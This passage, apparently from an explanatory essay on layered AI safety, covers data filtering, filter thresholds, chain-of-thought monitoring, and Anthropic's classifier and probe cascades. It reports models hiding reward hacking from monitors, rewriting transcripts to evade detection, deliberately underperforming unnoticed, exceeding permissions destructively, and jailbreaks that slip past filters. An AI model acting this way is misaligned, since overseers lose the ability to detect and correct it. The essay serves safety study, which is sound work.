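They also rewrote the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model. The table supports a weaker claim, because rewriting removed the whole advantage of filtering on the training questions but only about 60% of it on new questions. The 60% figure is rough because each model had only three runs. The test was also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps.

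Their theoretical result is harder to dismiss. They construct a model whose outputs contain no information about the correct answers, but which learns them in a single step. Showing that a model no longer contains some knowledge therefore doesn't prove that it will be slow to relearn it. Developers have to test resistance to relearning against particular attacks, and a new attack can lower their estimate of it after the weights are public.

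### Is safety a property of the model?

Some researchers think that work on the bottom layer is mostly misplaced. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output does harm usually depends on context that the model can't see. For example, a phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

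They say the same of biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask are about bioengineering in general, so a model could be sure of not helping only if it refused the whole field. They want the main defences outside the model, except for a few outputs, such as sexual images of children, that are harmful however they are used.

O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. AISI's point about access strengthens this reply, because copies of the weights don't include the filters and monitors outside the model.

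However, a defence "outside the model" can sit either on the route to the model or where the attacker tries to use the output. Filters and account monitors are on the route, so a person with the weights can leave them out. An email scanner checks the output where it is used, and it works just as well whether a stolen model or a person wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend defences of this second kind, and the reply doesn't apply to those. It does apply to account monitoring, which they themselves call a notable advantage of closed models. A provider can look back over hundreds of requests from one customer, which is far easier than judging each request alone.

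Defences at the point of use have to be ready before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI regards that lag as preparation time for defenders, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that organisations should prepare because nobody could keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious users any longer. Publishing a fix is the usual defence against a software flaw, but the fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. In an experiment that suggests how little time defenders may have, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to its *Open-weight models*.

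People disagree about how much harm open-weight models have caused so far. In early autumn 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking ability, had leaked in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Neither the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release nor the October wave is strong evidence about open weights, since attackers and defenders also use closed models.

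The better argument depends on the deployment and the kind of harm:

| Deployment | Example of misuse | Where to put most of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Phishing emails | Account monitoring, and scanners at the point of use |
| Open weights, ability that everyone needs | Phishing emails | Scanners at the point of use |
| Open weights, rare specialist knowledge | Help with a pathogen | Removal before training, and controls on laboratory materials |
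| Closed weights that someone may steal | Either | Weight security, with removal before training as a fallback |

Narayanan and Kapoor are clearly right about the first two rows, because removing training documents can't stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing other emails. Their argument is weaker in the third row. Much of bioengineering is general, but O'Brien and colleagues removed a fairly narrow set of topics and their models still did well in other subjects. The removal hurts the few legitimate users who need those topics, though modules like those of Roland and colleagues might reduce the harm.

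### Separate safety models

A developer who publishes a model's weights can also publish a safety model to use as a filter. Meta's Llama Guard is one example. OpenAI introduced another, gpt-oss-safeguard, in 2025, according to the references in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026).

This suits a company that wants to run a well-behaved product but can't afford to build its own filter. It can download both models, write a gateway that calls them in turn, and later replace the filter without changing the main model.

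A filter gives no protection against a user who doesn't want one, because the main model doesn't use the filter and runs just as well without it. A licence could require users to run the filter, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to comply.

The law could require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose. This would restore some upper layers for the many people who use open-weight models through a hosting company, but it wouldn't reach people who run the weights on their own machines. Governments could reach those people only by stopping the publication of weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

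## Can a safety layer rely on a model that has no specification and keeps changing?

Layering lets an engineer build on a lower layer without studying it, because the layer's interface has a specification. A program that saves a document through a file system can rely on reading the same document back. A model's interface specifies that text goes in and text comes out, but only statistics such as test scores describe the output's content.

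Every model meets some specifications, such as one that only requires the model to return the continuation its weights produce. A provider can replace the weights without violating that specification. The filters and monitors layered above the model may then work less well, because their developers tuned them to behavior of the old version that nobody had promised to preserve.

Test scores don't make up for the missing specification, because they cover only the kinds of prompts the testers sent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning, added six days after publication, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

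### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) argues that strict boundaries are hard to enforce around a learned component because people use machine learning exactly where they can't write down the desired behaviour without relying on data.

A machine learning model mixes its input signals, so a change to one can alter the influence of all the others. This is known as entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also applies to training settings and the choice of training data. If a developer adds French text to the next training run, the new version may also answer chemistry questions differently.

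Changes to the model cause trouble for any threshold set by hand. Suppose a filter scores each answer for how harmful it looks, and the gateway blocks answers above a threshold. With version 1 of the model, harmless answers score 30 on average and harmful ones 66, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Version 2 writes in a more technical style. Its harmless answers score slightly higher, averaging 35, while its harmful ones read more like textbook prose and score lower, averaging 58.

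| Model version | Threshold | Harmless answers blocked | Harmful answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3 | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 53.3 (unchanged) | 3.4% | 68% |
| 2 | 58.3 | 1% | 49% |
| 2 | 45.2 | 15% | 90% |

When the model changes, the filter still gives any particular text the same score. In Parnas's terms, the filter doesn't "use" the model, but whether it "blocks 90% of harmful answers" depends on both the filter and the model.

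The engineers will probably notice that the filter blocks more answers, but not that it misses more harmful ones. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, the share of all answers blocked rises from 1.1% to 3.4%, and users complain that the filter has become too strict. If the engineers raise the threshold until the complaints stop, the filter blocks only 49% of harmful answers. No threshold restores both of the original rates, because the scores of harmful and harmless answers now overlap more, so the filter needs retraining.

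Sculley and colleagues suggest learning thresholds from fresh test data instead of setting them by hand. For a safety filter, this means collecting harmful answers from each new version of the model before its release. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of an input signal until someone has checked its replacement, though frozen copies become outdated. They complain that systems pass predictions as bare numbers, with no record of which model produced them. If each threshold were stored with the model version it was tuned for, the gateway could check that the threshold and model match before starting.

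Two other problems that Sculley and colleagues describe also appear in safety stacks. One is the *correction cascade*, in which a team fixes a model's errors by training a second model on its output. For example, a filter might block too many nurses' questions about overdoses, so the team adds a small "appeals" model that uses the filter's scores to release medical questions. If the filter's developer later improves the scoring, the appeals model, which was trained on the old scores, may release the wrong questions. It can then be hard to improve either component without making the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues would rather train the first model to make the distinction directly, or accept the extra work of building a separate model.

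The other is the *undeclared consumer*, a system that uses a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. For example, a filter might write its scores to a log, and another team might start suspending accounts based on that log. The filter's owner then can't change the scores safely, even to improve them. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most convenient unless access controls stop them.

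### Contracts with probabilities

Even if nobody can specify exactly what a model will do, developers might still be able to specify how often a layer meets its guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, proposes this for agents. Its assume-guarantee contracts include a layer's assumption, its guarantee, and the probability that the guarantee holds when the assumption does.

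In their example, a carer asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed and leave residents alone during rest periods. A language model writes the plan, and three layers check it at different times, each when the information it needs becomes available.

| Layer | When it checks | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
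| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorised person made the request | The plan fits the request, the rules and ethical limits | Rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours |
| Operational | After it estimates the state of the building | The user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in conditions it is certified for | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
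| Functional | While the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee | No collisions, limited force, and a correction or safe stop after any violation | Pauses when a resident steps into the corridor |

The contracts form a chain because each guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Write *p*(U) for the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, *p*(O | U) for the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds given that the first one does, and *p*(F | O, U) for the third given both. Then:

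*p*(safe) = *p*(U) × *p*(O | U) × *p*(F | O, U)

With values of 99%, 99.5% and 99.8%, the system is safe about 98.3% of the time. If the developers know only how often each layer succeeds by itself, say 99% for all three, they can still be sure the system is safe at least 97% of the time. That is the worst case, in which no two layers ever fail together. The layers don't back each other up here, because the system counts as unsafe if any one guarantee is broken.

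The equation is useful because it gives each team a number to measure. It holds for any three events, so writing it down does not make the system safer.

For developers who know how often each pair of layers fails together, the paper also offers a sharper bound that adds the three pair rates to the 97%. This bound is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. If one cause breaks all of them in the same 1% of runs, each pair fails together 1% of the time, and the formula gives 100% safety when the true figure is 99%. Adding only two of the three pair rates would give a valid bound.

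Measuring the probabilities is harder than combining them. To claim with 95% confidence that a layer holds at least 99.9% of the time, a team needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. The steps of an agent's run aren't independent, because each depends on earlier ones, so 3,000 steps from a few long sessions are much weaker evidence. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but say that nobody has yet extended them to a stack of different layers. After a model update, the wording of the contracts stays the same, but the teams have to estimate every probability again from new runs.

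### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A success rate of 99.9% is an average, so it is a poor guide to how the layer performs against deliberate attacks. Someone who finds a wording among the failing 0.1% can send it repeatedly, and the layer will fail nearly every time. The developer could add to the contract the assumption that requests resemble those in the tests, but then an attack would not violate the contract only because the contract would no longer cover it.

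Bensalem and colleagues focus more on safety than security, and they acknowledge that one adversarial prompt may defeat several layers built on the same language model. They hope to replace all-or-nothing assumptions with *robust contracts*, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee only in proportion. This requires measuring the distance between two behaviours. Engineers have such a measure for speeds and positions, but not for the meaning of a plan. Attackers also look for small changes that have large effects.

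Parts of the chain can survive an attack if their limits come from a source the attacker can't reach. A controller that uses a physical model of the robot's arm to limit the arm's force works the same way whatever the prompt says. But the user layer in this design also passes down limits on speed and force, which it derives from people's roles and ethical rules. If a language model interprets those rules, an attacker who fools it might loosen those limits.

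For learned checks, it makes more sense to ask how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a relevant test in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company uses a monitor to look for *reward hacking* in training, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic hacks often enough to rate them a severe issue.

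Anthropic then took hacks that the monitor caught reliably and had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts to look more innocent. With one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. Training against the monitor would give a model far more than 50 attempts.

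### Putting a monitor's verdict into the reward

Training can let a monitor influence the model below it, even when a diagram of the running product shows no connection from the monitor down to the model. This happens when the monitor's verdict is part of the reward, the score that reinforcement learning uses to adjust the model's weights. The influence remains in the weights even after the monitor is removed.

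A model can avoid a monitor's penalty either by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of those, so the monitor flags 9% of all runs. After training, the monitor flags only 1%. The model may now misbehave in about 1.1% of runs, with the monitor still catching 90% of them, or it may still misbehave in 10% of runs, with the monitor catching only a tenth of them. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

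The best-known evidence that the second outcome can happen comes from 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts or answers. A less capable language model checked this text for signs of reward hacking. Plans to hack often appear openly in the reasoning, in phrases like "Let's hack", and the monitor caught more misbehaviour by reading the reasoning than by looking at the actions alone. When the researchers penalised incriminating reasoning, the model learned to leave it out but continued to hack.

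*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares different rewards in three training environments. In two of them, the model's reasoning became misleading and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward covered only the task. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made this worse in all three. It also slowed the growth of reward hacking, as intended, but the model still learned to hack and to hide it at the same time.

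Keeping the monitor out of the reward therefore seems necessary for preserving honest reasoning, but it isn't always enough.

### Readable reasoning as a dependency

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on the model to write that reasoning in a form others can understand. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many companies and institutes, gives two reasons why models might do so.

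The first reason is necessity. Nearly all leading models were then Transformers, a type of neural network that processes each token in a fixed number of stages. Results from a late stage can return to an early one only if the model writes them as text and reads them back, so a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through the written reasoning. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

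Necessity is closer to an interface guarantee because it follows from the architecture, but it covers only hard tasks. It guarantees that some information passes through the text, but not that people can understand it. Propensity is only a habit, which the next round of training can change.

To test whether Mythos Preview was using its reasoning as a private code, Anthropic replaced the reasoning text with a paraphrase. The model solved mathematics problems just as well, so the reasoning helped through its ordinary meaning. Anthropic also found that meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" helps the model slightly. The model can therefore do some calculation that leaves no trace in the text, though probably not long chains of dependent steps.

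Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from ordinary language, developers might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, and new architectures might let a model carry out long reasoning internally. They recommend that developers measure how monitorable each model is, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer could return to an earlier version if monitorability declined during training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measure that is easy to run, in which another language model grades the reasoning for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it includes all the steps needed to reach the answer.

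OpenAI's first large set of measurements was reassuring. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that Guan and colleagues at the company ran 13 evaluations in 2025. Reading a model's reasoning worked much better than monitoring its actions alone in nearly all settings, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale of leading models did not reduce monitorability. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation.

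In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But according to passages of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, monitorability also fell on the company's standard evaluations.

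The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its own reasoning text, up from 16.1% for Sol. It attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to *recurrent depth*, a design in which the network repeats some of its internal processing. If that is right, a change of architecture has weakened the guarantee from necessity, as Korbak and colleagues feared, even though the format of the interface stayed the same.

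OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This suggests better behaviour if the flags are equally reliable for both models. But if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, some of the drop could reflect the decline in monitorability. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries are separate evidence of improvement, to the extent that they judge only its actions.

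### How reasoning leaked into the reward

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to keep written reasoning out of the reward, and both have failed by accident.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes covered computer use, office tasks and some science problems. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reward code was what Sculley and colleagues call an undeclared consumer of the reasoning. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed the final model.

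Anthropic's August risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gave new estimates: leaks affected 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three versions of Opus. Anthropic had repeatedly believed it had closed almost every leak, then found more. By Mowshowitz's account, it now thinks the leaks made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor.

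OpenAI used a system that scans its training runs for leaks and found that the models grading transcripts had sometimes seen the reasoning as well as the answer. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that this probably did little harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and because monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training.

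Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, had seen a draft of OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the leak had raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts. They would make up 15 in a million attempts overall, too few to move OpenAI's averages, but in a large enough training run the lower grades could still teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. The reviewer put the chance that the leak had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%.

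The larger leaks were easy to find. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood suggests that someone could have inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of all inputs contained reasoning, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about one in 4,000. An earlier leak in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have missed it at least 99% of the time. For small leaks, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in stored transcripts and checking whether the reward changes.

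No path may lead from the reasoning to the reward, which is the reverse of the path test for filters. Saltzer's principle of no access by default also applies, so deleting the reasoning from every transcript before any reward code receives it would be safer than relying on each team to leave it out.

Even that would leave indirect paths. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give answers that look good can also make its reasoning look good. Developers also train new models partly on the output of old ones, which may pass on the old models' tendency to conceal. Redwood Research thinks either effect could matter more than OpenAI's small leak, and warns against focusing too much on such accidents.

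### May a monitor's findings ever shape training?

A developer who never acted on a monitor's findings would leave known problems in the model, and Korbak and colleagues don't ask for that. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could make the model substantially safer, and that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability. They object to making that trade without measuring it.

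One proposal is to change the reward so that the model's reasoning stays connected to its actions. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* adds a third term, which rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. With this term, the monitor's accuracy stayed high in all three environments, even though its verdict was also in the reward. The result is encouraging, but a developer would need to know that the term still works on misbehaviour that nobody thought to test.

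Another approach is to use separate monitors for training and evaluation. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which studies whether further training can make reasoning easier to monitor, uses one large model to judge attempts during reinforcement learning and three others to evaluate the result. If the trained model had only learned to score well with its judge, the other models' evaluations might show it. The separation isn't complete, since the judge and one of the evaluators both come from the Qwen family and may miss some of the same problems.

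Anthropic follows a stricter version of this rule. It keeps its outer layer of monitors and audits as a "test set" that it doesn't train against. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a simple separate test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. For subtle problems, the company says it applies a fix only when it is confident it understands the cause.

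Anthropic used this approach after early internal users saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions and destroy things while working around obstacles. It added training environments that penalised this behaviour but didn't reward finishing the task, so the model gained nothing by hiding the behaviour. The environments didn't copy the situations in which users had seen the problem, so those situations could still serve as a test.

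Monitors can influence training even when their verdicts aren't used in a reward. If developers keep changing the training until the monitors stop flagging problems, they select for models that the monitors don't catch. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors' findings inform training indirectly. It has deliberately left some known problems unfixed, including the model's tendency towards whistleblowing, because it hasn't yet analysed their causes well enough.

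## What is gained and lost when a monitor reads the model's internals?

A text filter can monitor any model because it needs only text, while a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Developers accept this restriction mainly because a good text filter takes a lot of compute, since it is itself a language model and has to process everything the main model reads and writes.

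Between 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic moved from filters entirely separate from the model to a design built around a probe. It published costs and test results for each step, so readers can estimate how much of the improvement came from reading the model's internals.

### Two separate filters

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that define what is allowed, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what isn't, such as help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial training examples. One filter read the user's prompt and the other read the model's answer.

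The filters targeted *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who could break the system, and this turned up one *universal* jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many questions.

The filters increased computation by 23.7% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Few people ask for help with chemical weapons, so nearly all of these refusals must have affected legitimate users.

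This was a clean design by Parnas's standards. Neither filter used the other or the model, so engineers could retrain any of the three without changing the other two.

### Why judging each side alone was too little

The separation between the two filters was also a weakness, because the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. "Yes, but only half as much" could be about salt or about a medicine, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell which.

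*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks on the original design. Some spread a harmful request across a long prompt so that the input filter didn't recognise it. Others got the model to phrase its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that hadn't seen the prompt.

The path test would not have found this problem. Every prompt went through the input filter and every answer through the output filter, so mediation was complete. But no component evaluated the prompt and answer together.

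Disguising a request makes the model's answer worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack of this kind and to 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

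### Reading the whole exchange

Anthropic's next design replaced the two filters with one *exchange classifier*. It evaluates the prompt first, then evaluates the prompt and the answer so far together after each batch of tokens the model writes. Anthropic didn't need a new kind of training for this, because its existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

Paid testers tried to find universal jailbreaks for both designs, using eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk failure when one strategy got useful answers to more than five of the eight. They considered an answer useful if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

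The testers found 13 high-risk failures in 695,000 queries against the two filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The classifier's failure rate per query was less than half the filters' rate. But with so few failures, a result at least this good for the classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two designs were equally hard to break. The two systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

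The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair of filters, because a larger model now read the answers. It was still a text filter and did not depend on the internals of the model it guarded.

### Checking most exchanges cheaply

A *cascade* reduces the compute needed by using a small classifier and a large one. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large classifier, which makes the final decision. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

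If the small classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the large one costs *c*₂, and the small one escalates a fraction *f* of the traffic, then:

average cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, both stages were text classifiers. The small one used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of the traffic. The average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 43% of what running the large classifier on everything would use. Anthropic also switched to newer classifier models and made its software more efficient. Together with the cascade, these changes reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

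Testers found 5 high-risk failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their jailbreaks worked on all eight questions, but experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

A cascade's average performance can hide a weakness. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that if an attacker can get the small, weak classifier to label a prompt harmless, the large, strong one never checks it. Under the path test, deleting the large classifier leaves a path to the user for about 90% of exchanges. Only the small classifier checks every exchange, so the system is at most as hard to break as that classifier.

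### How a linear probe works

The small classifier still used about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to process all the text. A probe avoids this work by using activations the main model has already computed.

A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant. For activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a constant *b*, the score is:

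*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

A standard formula converts the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Suppose a tiny model has three activations for the current token, 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0. The probe's weights are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and its constant is −2.0. The score is then 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.5 − 2.0 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 73%.

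A real model has thousands of activations in each of its layers, which here means stages of computation inside the network, not layers of the software stack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave their probe the activations from every layer at once, and it did worse when they used fewer layers.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the probe averages them. Four tokens that score −3, −3, 5 and −3 have an average of −1, which converts to a probability of 27%, so the result stays low despite the isolated spike. Four tokens that score 2, 3, 3 and 4 have an average of 3, or 95%. In training, Anthropic averaged over 16 tokens at a time. The probe in use keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

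Training the probe is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to classify the exchange while the model is still writing. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening, since one of the two is labelled harmful.

Anthropic's solution is to weight each position in the text by the probe's harm score there. With Anthropic's settings, a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. This matches how the filter works in use, where one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

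Reading a model's internals with a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion to read the same token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

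A probe is also faster because it can score a token as the model produces it, whereas a separate classifier has to wait for the token and then process it. This helps with streamed answers, where the user may read the text before a verdict arrives.

### The probe cascade

Anthropic's final design puts a probe in the first stage. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously, using Sonnet 4.5's own activations.
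2. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a text classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads both sides of the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier 0.45.
5. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses.

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the system refuses when the combined score is above 0. If the text classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the user gets the answer. If the text classifier gives 1, the combined score is 1.55 and the system refuses.

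Anthropic tested this on a month of real traffic starting 1 December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment, which normally means recording verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of 10 million exchanges, the text classifier would read 550,000 and users would get 5,000 refusals. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated would therefore still get an answer.

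Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one high-risk failure and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The table compares the four designs, with the classifier compute of the two filters set at 100.

| Design | Reads the model's internals? | Classifier cost | High-risk failures | Refusals per 10 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
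| Two filters, rebuilt for comparison | No | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | No | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 3,800 |
| Text cascade | No | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 3,600 |
| Probe cascade | Yes | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5,000 |

### How much did the probe contribute?

The probe didn't cause the 87% fall in refusals that Anthropic emphasises, from 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%. When Anthropic rebuilt the old two-filter design for the comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop must have other causes, such as different thresholds or training. The probe cascade refuses about 1,400 more exchanges in every 10 million than the text cascade does.

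The tests don't show that the probe made the system harder to break, either. If the text cascade and the probe cascade were equally strong, the probe cascade would do at least this well about half the time. There is better evidence for reading both sides of the exchange, which all three newer designs do. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two filters, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. (This is a rough comparison, because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between tests.)

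The clear gain is lower cost. The original filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the rebuilt version of those filters cost about the same, the text cascade would add 6.6% and the probe cascade 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. On this estimate, about three quarters of the saving came from cascading, newer classifiers and better engineering, none of which required reading the model's internals. The probe then cut the remaining cost by a factor of eight.

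For a company that spends $1 billion a year running a model, that last step would still save nearly $60 million.

The probe may also detect things that text classifiers miss. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested several classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the text classifier based on Haiku 4.5, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the text classifier worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe and the text classifier disagreed more often about which exchanges were suspicious.

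Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activity. This is plausible, but the stored attacks can't establish it, because the attackers weren't trying to fool a probe.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the prompt. These requests are hard to classify because a criminal and a security engineer may ask nearly the same question.

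The researchers' chosen probe cost over 10,000 times less to run than language models they prompted to do the same job. The table shows the percentage error rates of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 8.7 |
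| Attacks reworded by another model missed | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Weighted average of all errors | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The weighted average mostly reflects false alarms on ordinary requests, which count ten times as much as missed attacks. A company with a lot of harmless traffic might reasonably choose these weights, but they make both systems look better at stopping attacks than they are.

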